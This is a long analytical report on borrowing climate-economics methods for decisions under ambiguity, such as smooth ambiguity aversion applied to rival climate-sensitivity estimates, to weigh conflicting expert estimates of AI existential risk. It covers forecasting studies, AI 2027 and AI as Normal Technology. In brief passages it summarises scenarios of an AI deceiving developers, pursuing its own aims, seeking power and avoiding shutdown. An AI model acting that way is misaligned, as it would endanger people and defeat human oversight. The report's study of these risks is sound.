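# Climate model ensembles and rival views of AI risk as inputs to decisions under ambiguity

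## How climate economists turn rival estimates into a decision

Economists use the word "risk" for uncertainty where the odds are known, as with a fair coin, and "ambiguity" for uncertainty that no single probability distribution represents well. The part of decision theory that deals with choices of the second kind is called decision-making under ambiguity, and climate policy is a standard example. A government that sets a carbon tax would like to know how much the planet will warm, but climate scientists have published many conflicting estimates, and nobody yet has an objective way to choose among them.

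Since the early 2000s, a small group of climate economists has borrowed tools from decision theory to deal with rival estimates. With these tools, a government can rank its policies without discarding any of the estimates. Their main appeal is that scientists don't have to settle their differences first.

Disagreement about AI risk looks superficially similar to disagreement about climate. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites a study in which a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting loss) at 0.25 and a group of "skeptics" put it at 0.001. The estimates differ by a factor of 250. A government considering licences for AI developers, or a pause in development, may have to act long before either group persuades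 the other. Whether the climate tools would carry over to that decision depends on how they work.

### Ellsberg's bet

The economist Daniel Ellsberg gave the classic demonstration of ambiguity in 1961. In one version, two urns each hold 100 balls. Urn A has 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn B also has only red and black balls, but you don't know how many of each. You choose an urn, draw one ball, and win $100 if it is the winning colour. Many people prefer urn A whether the winning colour is red or black.

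If you prefer urn A for red, any probability you assign to drawing red from urn B must be below one half. If you also prefer urn A for black, the same is true for black. But the two probabilities have to add up to one, so if your choices reflect your beliefs, no single probability distribution describes what you believe about urn B.

Economists have long argued over whether this is a mistake. Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms of rational choice imply that a rational person acts on one probability distribution, so a strict Bayesian has to treat Ellsberg's bettors as confused. Ellsberg objected, according to *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, that Savage's framework seems to contain no uncertainty that differs from risk. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2010), in *Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, side with Ellsberg. They point out that people often stick to their choices in his experiments even after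 someone has shown them the inconsistency, whereas in other well-known paradoxes of choice people often change their minds. This evidence is suggestive at best, since people can persist in a mistake after it has been explained to them.

Their better argument is that when information is incomplete, inconsistent or missing, a planner should not have to summarize it in a single probability distribution. Savage himself thought his theory suited only "small worlds", in which a person can imagine every contingency beforehand, and the climate of the next two centuries is hardly such a world.

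### From a set of priors to a choice

A prior is the probability distribution someone assigns to the possibilities before seeing new evidence. A bettor facing urn B may take several priors seriously at once, and together they form her set of priors. For simplicity, suppose she thinks urn B holds either 10 or 90 red balls, and she values every dollar equally, so utility equals money. A bet on red from urn B then has an expected utility of 10 under one prior and 90 under the other. A bet on urn A has an expected utility of 50 under either prior.

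Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989 that she judge each option by its expected utility under the least favourable prior in the set. This is maxmin expected utility. Write a for the option, m for a prior, and EU_m(a) for the expected utility of a if prior m is right. The score of an option is then

V(a) = the lowest EU_m(a) over all m in the set,

and she picks the option with the highest score. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes the rule as a worst-case calculation over a whole set of plausible distributions. Red from urn B scores 10. Black from urn B also scores 10, because the worst case is now the urn with 90 red balls. Urn A scores 50 for either colour, so the rule yields exactly the pair of choices that no single probability could explain.

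A problem with maxmin is that the worst prior in the set determines the decision, however far-fetched that prior is. Millner and his co-authors raise the same objection to robust control, a related technique from macroeconomics, which they say assumes the most extreme aversion to ambiguity and makes no use of the scientific literature on likelihoods.

They use the smooth ambiguity model instead, which Peter Klibanoff and colleagues published in 2005. Its formula is

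V(a) = Σ p_m φ(EU_m(a)).

As before, V(a) is the score of policy a, and EU_m(a) is its expected utility if prior m is right. The sum runs over all the priors in the set. The decision-maker gives each prior m a second-order weight p_m, and the weights add up to one. She applies an increasing function, φ (phi), to each expected utility before averaging the results. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility with all the priors blended into one. If φ is concave, so that it flattens out as expected utility rises, a loss under one prior lowers the score by more than an equal gain under another prior raises it. Of two policies with the same average expected utility, the one that varies more across the priors therefore tends to score lower.

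If φ is the square root and the two priors for urn B get equal weight, the average of √10 and √90 is √40, so the bettor values the bet like a sure 40 dollars, 10 less than the bet on urn A. If she were told that a fair coin decided which urn she got, she would value the same bet at 50, so the 10-dollar difference is the price she puts on not knowing those odds.

The working paper measures the strength of this attitude with one number, ξ (xi), the coefficient of relative ambiguity aversion. For positive utilities, φ(U) = U^(1 − ξ) / (1 − ξ), and the square root corresponds to ξ = 0.5. For the bet on urn B, arithmetic gives the following.

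| Ambiguity aversion ξ | Sure sum worth as much as the bet (dollars) | Weight on the unfavourable prior after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 75% |
| 2 | 18 | 98.8% |
| 10 | 10.80 | over 99.9% |
| No limit (maxmin) | 10 | 100% |

The last column needs explaining. Suppose that a planner nudges her policy a little and asks whether V rises. The change in expected utility under each prior enters the sum multiplied by p_m and by φ′(EU_m(a)), the slope of φ at that prior's expected utility. So she acts as if her weights were

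p̂_m = p_m φ′(EU_m(a)) / Σ p_n φ′(EU_n(a)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over every prior n and makes the new weights add up to one. A concave φ is steepest where expected utility is low, and that is why the pessimistic priors gain. The slope of the square root at 10 is three times its slope at 90, which turns weights of 50:50 into 75:25.

These adjusted weights depend on the policy and do not represent a new opinion about which prior is true. A policy that greatly raises expected utility under the model where it is lowest also reduces that model's extra weight. Ambiguity aversion favours more abatement (cuts in emissions) only when abatement narrows the gap between the models' expected utilities.

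### Twenty estimates of how much the planet will warm

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in global mean surface temperature after carbon dioxide doubles. Millner and his co-authors took 20 published probability densities for it, which Malte Meinshausen and colleagues had collected in 2009. Each density is a curve that shows how probable each value is. Some are narrow and some have long tails towards very high warming.

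*Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, in its revised 2013 version, explains more fully than the first version why not to average the curves or pick the best one. The estimates rest on different model structures, statistical methods and data. They aren't independent, and nobody knows how to correct for that. Scientists have also already used the historical temperature record to produce the curves, so it can't serve as a neutral test of them. Any weights would be largely subjective, and an average would mix them with probabilities that scientists got by comparing a model with data. The smooth ambiguity model still needs weights, but the curvature of φ keeps them separate from those probabilities.

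The study used DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy, to translate temperature into human welfare. In DICE, capital and labour produce output, production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming, after a delay, destroys part of output. A "damage function" determines how much is destroyed.

The calculation starts with an abatement path fixed in advance. DICE is run along that path for values of climate sensitivity between 1°C and 10°C, and each run gives a stream of consumption over roughly two centuries. Averaging the resulting utility under each of the 20 densities gives 20 expected utilities for the same path. Applying φ to each expected utility, weighting each result by 1/20 and adding them up gives the path's score. The score is then converted into the constant level of consumption per head that would be just as good, and the reported result is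 the percentage by which the path raises that level over business as usual. The main path is designed to hold carbon dioxide at twice its pre-industrial concentration, or 560 parts per million.

Two of these choices keep the computation manageable. Ideally, one would solve for the best path and let the planner learn along the way. But with 20 densities, each summarised by two numbers that change with every new observation, and 19 independent weights, the planner would have to track 59 quantities in addition to the economy and the climate. The paper therefore compares ready-made paths and replaces gradual learning with two extremes, in which the planner either finds out which density is right after a single 30-year step or never finds out. The result with gradual learning should lie somewhere between them, and under standard damages the two extremes give almost the same answer.

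The equal weights are harder to defend. The 2013 article justifies them by the principle of insufficient reason, which says to treat possibilities alike when there is no ground for distinguishing them. The 2010 working paper had considered this justification but rejected it as unsatisfactory, and called for careful elicitation of the weights instead. It also raised the harder question of whether a planner who is unsure about the weights needs a third layer of weights over them, and then a fourth. The authors say they are uneasy about this problem but do not resolve it.

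### The size of the ambiguity effect

With Nordhaus's standard damages, ambiguity aversion hardly matters. Millner and colleagues found that the 560 ppm path raises welfare by 0.63% over business as usual when ambiguity aversion (ξ) is 0, and by 0.76% when ξ is 50. Laboratory experiments suggest values of ξ between about 5 and 10, so 50 is far outside the plausible range. The relationship is close to a straight line, so ξ = 10 would add about 0.03 percentage points. For a stricter path, aimed at 420 ppm, the gain nearly triples over the same range of ξ, but only from about 0.09% to about 0.25%.

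The standard damage function puts the loss from 5°C of warming at only 6.5% of output. Five degrees is more than the temperature difference between today and the depths of the last ice age. No data support any particular figure for the loss at that level, so modellers estimate losses at around 2.5°C of warming and extend the curve. The paper therefore repeats the exercise with a steeper function from the economist Martin Weitzman. Both functions give a loss of 1.7% of output at 2.5°C, but Weitzman's rises to 9% at 4°C and 25% at 5°C.

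The gains are now much larger. With the same 560 ppm path, a discount rate on utility of 0.1% a year and the same attitude to risk, Millner and colleagues report a gain of about 20% for a planner who is neutral about ambiguity and about 45% for one with ξ = 10. The gain then levels off as ξ grows, because all the weight is already on the most pessimistic density. These figures are comparable with the working paper's because both come from the same design.

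The 20 densities disagree most about very high climate sensitivities, and under standard damages even those do little harm to consumption. All 20 expected utilities are therefore close together, and there is almost no spread for φ to penalise. In the urn example, one expected utility was nine times the other, which is why ξ = 10 was nearly maxmin there but is close to irrelevant here. With steep damages, the same scientific disagreement implies a large disagreement about how poor people might become.

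The authors relate this to a formula for the social discount rate ρ, the rate at which a planner marks down future consumption:

ρ = δ + ημ − (η²/2)(σ² + σ₀²) − ξ|1 − η²|σ₀²/2.

Here δ is the discount rate on utility, η measures aversion to risk and to unequal consumption over time, and μ is average growth in consumption. The variance of growth within a model is σ², and the variance of mean growth between models is σ₀². Ambiguity aversion appears only in the last term, where it is multiplied by the disagreement between models. It lowers ρ, so the future counts for more. Under standard damages, both variances were less than a millionth of mean growth in every period, so the last term is nearly zero. The term is exactly zero when η is 1, whatever the value of ξ. The formula assumes that growth is normally distributed, which isn't true in the simulations, so it explains the direction of the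 results better than their size.

Replacing the standard damage function with the steep one raises the gain from 0.63% to about 20%, even with no ambiguity aversion. The choice of function also determines how much ambiguity aversion can matter, since raising ξ from 0 to 10 adds about 25 percentage points under the steep function and almost nothing under the standard one. Yet the set of priors does not include the damage function. The stated reason is that climate sensitivity is the only uncertainty for which credible densities exist, while estimates of damages and future abatement costs rest on loose extrapolation and intuition. The method therefore formally models only the best-understood disagreement and reduces the disagreement about damages, on which the size of the ambiguity effect depends, to a choice between two curves.

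Later climate work has tried to widen the set of models. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) compares policies across 100 structures for climate-economy models and ranks them by regret (how far a policy falls short of the best one for each possible world) instead of expected utility. Its most robust policy fully decarbonises by 2050, faster than averaging the models would suggest, and limits warming to an average of 2.2°C across the scenarios. But according to the survey *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), the most common response to deep uncertainty is still sensitivity analysis, in which modellers change an assumption and check whether the result holds.

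### What the method takes for granted

Millner and his co-authors could run their calculation because several conditions were already met. They discuss only some of these. The list below is this report's own analysis of what the method needs.

1. Common states and outcomes. All 20 densities describe the same quantity, climate sensitivity, and the same model turns each value of it into consumption. The 20 expected utilities are therefore comparable, and it makes sense to add them up.
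2. Agreement on which way the policy works. The densities differ about how much warming a tonne of carbon dioxide causes. None of them, as the authors use them, has abatement making the climate warmer. Uncertainty about the cost of abatement could pull the other way, and the authors argue that it is too small to reverse the result.
3. Priors that do not depend on the policy. Climate sensitivity is a property of the planet. A carbon tax changes how much carbon dioxide goes into the air, but it leaves all 20 curves where they were.
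4. A way to learn. The authors leave learning out of their calculation for practical reasons, but they can say what it would consist of: new temperature observations would reshape each density and shift the weights between them.
5. A documented source for each prior. Behind every curve is a published study with a model, a statistical method and data that a critic can inspect, even though scientists' own judgements also shape the curves.

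The paper also assumes that there are no surprises, meaning that the true behaviour of the climate and the economy lies somewhere within the model, and it describes this as a strong assumption.

### Putting the AI camps in place of the densities

The proposal for AI is to keep the formula but replace the densities with one prior from each camp, concerned and skeptical, or one from each forecaster. The policy a becomes a measure such as a licensing regime or a limit on the computing power developers may use, instead of an abatement path. A planner then scores each policy under each prior, applies φ, and chooses the policy with the highest V. She doesn't have to decide who is right about AI or treat the average of 0.25 and 0.001 as anyone's considered opinion.

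As of October 2026, no published study seems to have applied this whole method to the AI camps with numbers. The closest studies do only part of it. Lohn comes closest on how to describe and combine experts' beliefs, but he does not go on to rank policies. He argues that a single probability hides how much an expert doesn't know, and splits each opinion into three parts that add up to one: certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first part divided by the sum of the first two. A skeptic with 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5 then has a probability of 0.001, and a concerned expert with 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998 has a probability of 0.25. Both are equally certain that catastrophe will happen, so the 250-fold difference comes entirely from how they divide the rest between certainty that it won't and ignorance. Lohn made these figures up to show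 what is mathematically possible, since nobody had asked the two groups the extra questions.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines what probability of catastrophe a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster economic growth from AI. It also describes two polarised camps of experts, who regard AI as either a controllable tool or an uncontrollable agent. But its scenarios are illustrative. The paper breaks the probability of doom into four component probabilities and notes that, as far as its authors know, nobody has yet elicited expert estimates of them. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) opens with conflicting expert predictions about AI as an example of why planners need robust rules, then illustrates its theory with treatment choice, asset pricing and macroeconomics.

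If catastrophe has a utility of 0 and its absence a utility of 1, expected utility is 0.75 for the concerned camp and 0.999 for the skeptics. With equal weights and ξ = 10, the formula gives the concerned camp an adjusted weight of about 95%. If the two utilities are 10 and 11 instead, the same ξ gives that camp about 56%. The change would make no difference under ordinary expected utility, where only the differences between utilities matter. According to a footnote in the working paper, any calibration of ξ depends on how one scales utility. Climate economists can at least tie the scale to consumption and to experiments with money, but it is much less clear what would fix it for human extinction.

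A more basic problem with this calculation is that it includes no policy. The formula needs EU_m(a) for every option a. For climate, DICE supplies this by computing a stream of consumption for each choice of density and path. But the figures 0.25 and 0.001 come with no estimate of how much a licensing law or a pause would change them.

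## Shared physics in climate models, competing structures in AI risk

Two scientists who disagree about climate sensitivity can each enter their own value in the same line of DICE's code and compare the results. This is a parametric disagreement, in which both sides accept the model but differ over a value in it. In a structural disagreement, the two sides differ over which causes, variables and outcomes belong in the model, so a number that one side considers important may have no place in the other's model.

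Anyone who wants to use the climate method on AI risk has to know which kind of disagreement separates the camps.

### What climate models have in common

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and oceans into boxes, often about 100 kilometres across in the atmosphere, and calculates how conditions in each box change from one time step to the next. The calculation follows conservation laws, so air, water, energy and momentum can move between boxes but can't appear from nowhere. It also includes radiative transfer, the physics of how sunlight and infrared radiation pass through a gas. Rival modelling groups use much the same laboratory measurements for this part of the calculation.

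The groups run the same experiments too. In one of them, each group abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide in its model and lets the simulated planet warm. Through the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, the groups publish their results as a common list of variables in common units, so anyone can lay the temperature curves on top of each other. (Many groups also share code, which makes agreement between their models weaker evidence than it looks.)

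The differences begin with processes smaller than a box. A cumulus cloud may be only a kilometre wide, so the model can't simulate it directly. Modellers instead use a formula to estimate the cloud in a box from the box's average temperature, humidity and motion. They call this parameterisation, and different groups use different formulas. Low clouds over the oceans cause the most difficulty. They reflect a lot of sunlight and trap little heat, so if warming thins them out, the planet warms further.

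The reason one number can summarise so much of this is a simple energy balance:

N = F − λT.

Here F is the extra heat the added carbon dioxide traps, T is the rise in surface temperature, and λ (lambda) is the additional heat the planet sheds to space for each degree of warming. N is the remainder, which continues to heat the planet. Warming stops when N reaches zero, at T = F/λ. For doubled carbon dioxide, F is about 3.9 watts per square metre, and the T at which warming stops is the climate sensitivity.

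λ is itself a sum, and clouds are one term in it. In round figures from the 2021 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a warmer planet radiates about 3.2 watts more per square metre for each degree. Water vapour and related changes in the atmosphere take back about 1.3, and melting snow and ice about 0.35. Before clouds, that leaves 1.55 and a sensitivity of 2.5°C. If clouds take back another 0.4, close to the panel's central estimate, the sensitivity is 3.4°C. If they take back 0.9, near the top of the panel's range, it is 6°C. (The panel's overall best estimate, which draws on other evidence as well, is 3°C.)

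Two groups may therefore use quite different equations for clouds, but their disagreement affects DICE only through one term in the sum that gives λ. Dividing by λ also helps explain why so many of the 20 densities have long upper tails, because equal steps in the cloud term produce larger and larger steps in sensitivity as λ shrinks.

Climate sensitivity is a single number that doesn't show where rain will fall, and λ isn't quite constant, because it depends on which parts of the ocean warm first. But damage in DICE depends on global mean temperature, and climate sensitivity summarizes most of the physics relevant to that.

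### Structural disputes inside climate economics

Climate scientists have structural disagreements as well as parametric ones, such as which parameterisation scheme to use. One group may represent convection with variables that another group's scheme lacks, and no setting of the second scheme's parameters will then reproduce the first. The economist can ignore this structural difference because the modellers can run both schemes and report a sensitivity for each.

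Economists disagree about the structure of damage functions, specifically which variable temperature acts on. In DICE, a hot year destroys a share of that year's output. Some economists think that warming also slows growth, in which case losses compound. If warming lowers annual growth from 2% to 1.5%, output after a century is 39% lower than it would have been, even if no single year looks like a disaster. Both of the curves that Millner and colleagues compared reduce output directly, so their comparison covered only one of these structures.

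Tipping points raise the same problem. A modeller has to decide whether to include the collapse of an ice sheet or of the Atlantic overturning circulation, and then what triggers it. Climate sensitivity can't settle this because its standard definition holds the ice sheets fixed.

Climate modeling and AI risk therefore differ in degree. Climate economists can turn structural disputes about how emissions affect global temperature into different values of a parameter, but this is much harder to do for disputes about damages and tipping points.

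### Two accounts of where AI is heading

Two widely read accounts of AI's future, published within two weeks of each other in April 2025, illustrate how far apart views of AI risk are.

*AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen and colleagues (2025), is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that trains AI systems mainly to do AI research. By the spring of 2027, one of these systems writes code better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Progress in algorithms speeds up only about fourfold, because the copies share limited computing power for experiments, but a later system makes a year's progress in a week. Meanwhile, China has stolen one of the models, and the American and Chinese governments each fear that the other will pull ahead.

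OpenBrain's researchers then find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them and has aims of its own. From this point, the story has two endings. In one, a committee of company leaders and officials continues development, and superintelligent systems (far better than the best humans at every cognitive task) kill humanity with biological weapons in 2030. In the other, the committee slows development, researchers rebuild the system so that they can follow its reasoning, and humanity survives with a very small group of people in charge.

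The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*. In slides of the same title, Narayanan divides AI's development and adoption into invention, innovation and diffusion. Language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is an innovation, a product built on that invention. Diffusion begins when individuals use such products to make simple apps, and ends much later, once people and institutions have adapted to the technology. Narayanan stresses that testing a model doesn't reveal whether a product built on it will be useful.

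Each stage has its own timescale, and the later ones are slow. "AI as Normal Technology" makes a comparison with electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from it because their owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. In a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), the paper criticises both utopian and dystopian visions for treating AI as "akin to a separate species".

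| | *AI 2027* | *AI as Normal Technology* |
|---|---|---|
| Main causal steps | AI automates AI research, progress accelerates, and a system with the wrong aims gains power | Researchers invent methods, firms build products, and institutions adapt over decades |
| Actors | One leading company, the American and Chinese governments, and AI systems with aims of their own | Firms, workers, users and regulators, with AI as a tool that people can control |
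| Limits on speed | Computing power for experiments | Safety requirements, the need to learn from real use, and the pace of organisational change |
| Bad outcomes | Human extinction, or rule by a small group | Accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment, as well as inequality and concentrated power |

The two lists overlap, since both include arms races and AI systems that don't do what their developers intended. A planner can't reduce the remaining differences to the date superintelligence arrives, with an early distribution for Kokotajlo's group and a late one for Narayanan and Kapoor, because Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". Giving them a late distribution would mean inventing a prior for a quantity they consider ill-defined.

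Conversely, how long hospitals or law firms take to adopt a new tool is central for Narayanan and Kapoor but hardly matters in *AI 2027*, where the decisive events happen inside one company before most of the economy has had time to adapt. If Kokotajlo's group came to believe that hospitals would take twice as long to adopt new tools, their scenario could stay much the same.

The two views also lead people to treat evidence differently. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, some disappointed users became more sympathetic to the idea of AI as a normal technology. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor tell them that they may not have understood the thesis. It concerns how slowly society absorbs a technology, so one release, whether underwhelming or impressive, is weak evidence for or against it. The guide also observes that contradictory worldviews can each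 seem almost tautological to the people who hold them.

### Eight weeks of argument between the camps

Essays exaggerate differences because each set of authors picks its own terms. Asking both camps the same questions is a fairer test, and the Forecasting Research Institute did this in April and May 2023. In its earlier tournament, the median AI expert had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster" (a generalist with an outstanding forecasting record) had put it at 0.38%. The participants had barely persuaded each other, and critics suspected that they hadn't engaged with the arguments.

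*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the second attempt, which involved 22 people. The 11 skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had given extinction a probability below 1% in the tournament. The 11 members of the concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists familiar with AI, whom the organisers expected to give existential catastrophe a probability above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. Because the organisers selected people for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

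For eight weeks the participants read, forecast, argued on an online forum and held one-to-one video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The project defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or a collapse that keeps world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

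At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%, the figures Lohn cites. At the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. The debate contributed little to even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed the change to policy responses to AI risk, when GPT-4 had just come out.

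Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the stalemate. In a closing survey, each side could state most of the other's best arguments in nearly the same terms the other side used. People who enter such projects rarely change sides anyway. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had done joint research with their opponents, found that about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

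The most useful part of the experiment here is the search for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned the best into 33 questions that take about ten minutes each to forecast and four that take about an hour each. Nearly all of them will have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated the probability of a "yes" and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if the answer were "yes". The researchers used these answers to calculate the corresponding estimate for a "no".

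The crux expected to bring the camps closest together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the median pair of participants on this question. Yael, from the concerned group, started at 22.9%, and Blake, a skeptic, at 0.20%. (Both names are aliases.) If a group did reach that conclusion, Yael would rise to 30.5% and Blake to only 0.22%, which would put them further apart. If none did, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move.

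The researchers weighted these two cases by a pooled 22% chance of yes and measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, which gave an expected gap of 21.48 percentage points, down from 22.7. (A plain weighted average of the two gaps is about 21.7 points.) This is why the study found that its best crux would close about 5% of the gap. On average, the pair would converge because Yael becomes less worried if the answer is no.

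Much of the 5% follows from arithmetic, so it doesn't prove a structural split. A forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to ending up above 1%. People who are very sure will expect to stay sure, whether or not they share a model with their opponents.

The concerned group and the skeptics shared only one top crux (a question whose answer would change their views), which was whether their own peers would change their minds. The concerned group's other top cruxes were the views of alignment researchers (who work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), war between major powers, dangerous abilities in AI models and a solution to the alignment problem. The skeptics' included whether technologies capable of killing everyone were on the way, whether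 an AI would swing a democratic election by itself, and whether developers would have to shut down an expensive system because it had sought power.

The alignment question shows the difference most clearly. If by 2030 there were a theoretical solution that most people who have thought carefully about it expect to work, the median concerned participant's risk estimate would drop from 25% to 2%, while the median skeptic's would stay at 0.10%. If the camps used the same model with different numbers, both estimates should fall, though perhaps not by the same factor. The result may have less interesting explanations, since the forecasts took about ten minutes each and a skeptic might not be persuaded by a panel chosen by the concerned side to decide whether the solution counted. But the pattern recurs. When the question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve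 their own risk estimates, seven of the nine skeptics who answered would not have changed their estimates at all. Learning the answer would have widened the gap between the middle pair by about 10%.

On one question, members of the same camp disagreed with each other. The researchers asked how participants would change their estimates of the risk of catastrophe if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten would raise their estimates, eight would lower them, and four would leave them unchanged. Some reasoned that such growth would require very powerful AI, and others that it would show people had such AI under control. Climate scientists would be in a similar position if they disagreed about whether a high thermometer reading was evidence of warming or of cooling.

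The best evidence that the dispute is parametric comes from a survey about the longer term, which a participant suggested. It covered a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10.

| When one of the bad outcomes happens | Median of concerned group | Median of skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
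| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

Medians for the separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole. Over a thousand years the camps nearly agree, and their remaining dispute seems to be about dates. Both groups also thought AI would very likely outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned group. Yet the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by a median year of 2045, compared with 2450 for the skeptics. To explain the long interval, skeptics mentioned tasks that would still need a person, slow progress in robotics, and the time businesses take to adopt anything new. Slow adoption is also part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

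However, the two groups disagree more than their totals show, because the totals add up different events. For the period to 2100, the concerned group gave a 12% probability to an AI intentionally causing human extinction, 600 times the skeptics' 0.02%. The skeptics gave a higher probability than the concerned group to a collapse in well-being caused by people misusing AI, 4% against 2%. A policy aimed at misuse would address a different part of the 30% and 40% totals than a policy aimed at AI systems with their own goals.

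The researchers traced part of the dispute to starting points that have little to do with AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, the skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor refuse to compare AI to a separate species in this way. The comparison would be hard to express as a parameter because it determines which past events count as evidence.

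According to the summary, concerned participants also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader replied that this difference may come from the positions the two groups had to defend rather than from a general habit of mind, since people who predict a break with the past need an argument for it, while those who expect continuity can point to the record. Another answered that this doesn't help the concerned side much, since long arguments about the future usually turn out to be wrong.

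### One chain of probabilities for everyone

There is a way to put all these people into one model, and a number of them have already used it. In a 2021 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

1. Developers are able to build capable AI systems that make plans and understand their situation (65%).
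2. They have good reasons to build and use them (80%).
3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to make than systems that will but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use do seek power, with serious consequences (65%).
5. The problem grows until humanity has permanently lost control (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to about 10%.

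*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in the Future Fund's 2022 essay contest, takes this chain as the standard model of the problem. Its author, a health economist, searched two online forums for explicit models with probabilities and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that kept his structure but changed the numbers. The author then surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey assumed that human-level AI would be invented and added a step to separate AI that escapes control from AI that someone deliberately sets a catastrophic task. Multiplying the average answers gave 18.7%, fairly close to the 23.2% average when respondents estimated the overall risk directly.

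A common chain is useful because it shows where people differ. Self-described experts gave an average of 76% to the step in which AI grows powerful enough to disempower humanity, compared with 57% for the whole sample, and the two averages were within seven points of each other on every other step. A planner can conclude that research on whether people could contain a misbehaving AI is worth more than another survey on economic incentives.

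The essay became known for a different number, which came from a simulation. To represent uncertainty about each step, the author borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the search for alien civilisations. A computer picks one respondent's answer for step one, another's for step two and so on, multiplies them, and repeats this 5,000 times. Because no probability can exceed one, a very low answer for any step keeps the product low whatever the other answers are. About half of the simulated results were below 3%, while around 5% were at least 50%. The geometric mean, which very low results strongly influence, was 1.6%.

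A planner should be careful with the 1.6%, because ordinary expected utility depends on the simple average of the simulated risks. Since the computer draws each answer independently, that average should be close to the product of the average answers, 18.7%, which is where the exercise started. The essay concedes that whether 1.6% represents fair betting odds is debatable. For a planner who is averse to ambiguity and treats each simulated result as a prior, the wide spread raises the effective risk instead of lowering it, because the high-risk results gain weight.

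Drawing the answers independently is also a problem. Suppose one respondent says 90% at all six steps and another says 30%. Multiplying each respondent's answers gives 53% and 0.07%, which average about 27%. If a computer mixes their answers at random, the average falls below 5%, and 62 of the 64 possible combinations are views that neither respondent holds. People's answers tend to be correlated because they come from a wider picture of how AI will develop. The author acknowledges that correlation between the steps is a serious weakness of the method, and thinks a better statistician could deal with it.

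In a CSET brief, Lohn imagines a six-sided die with a star on one face and possibly on three others. He gives two numbers for rolling a star, 1/6 for how confident you can be that it will happen and 4/6 for how plausible it is. If every step in a six-step chain had that same range, the product could be anywhere from 0.002% to 9%. Even a range that wide would not address the objection that the chain has the wrong steps.

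That objection came up in the adversarial collaboration. Skeptics argued that many things would all have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100. Concerned participants could state this argument, but their own first argument was the reverse, that many things would all have to go right for humanity to survive. With six independent steps, each 50% likely to go wrong, the chance of catastrophe is 1.6% if all six must go wrong to cause it, and 98.4% if all six must go right to prevent it. The two results differ only because the model combines the same probabilities differently. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the concerned participants' argument is missing from the skeptics' account of what they believe, which suggests that the two sides understood each other less completely than the closing survey implied.

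The essay tests its structure to some extent by merging some of Carlsmith's steps, which made extremely low results rarer and hardly changed the geometric mean. But the shorter version still assumes that every step has to go wrong. The literature search could not have found many alternatives, because it left out writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, who argue for serious risk without attaching probabilities to a series of steps. Reviewers of Carlsmith's report were willing to put probabilities on his steps, but this is weak evidence that everyone accepts the structure.

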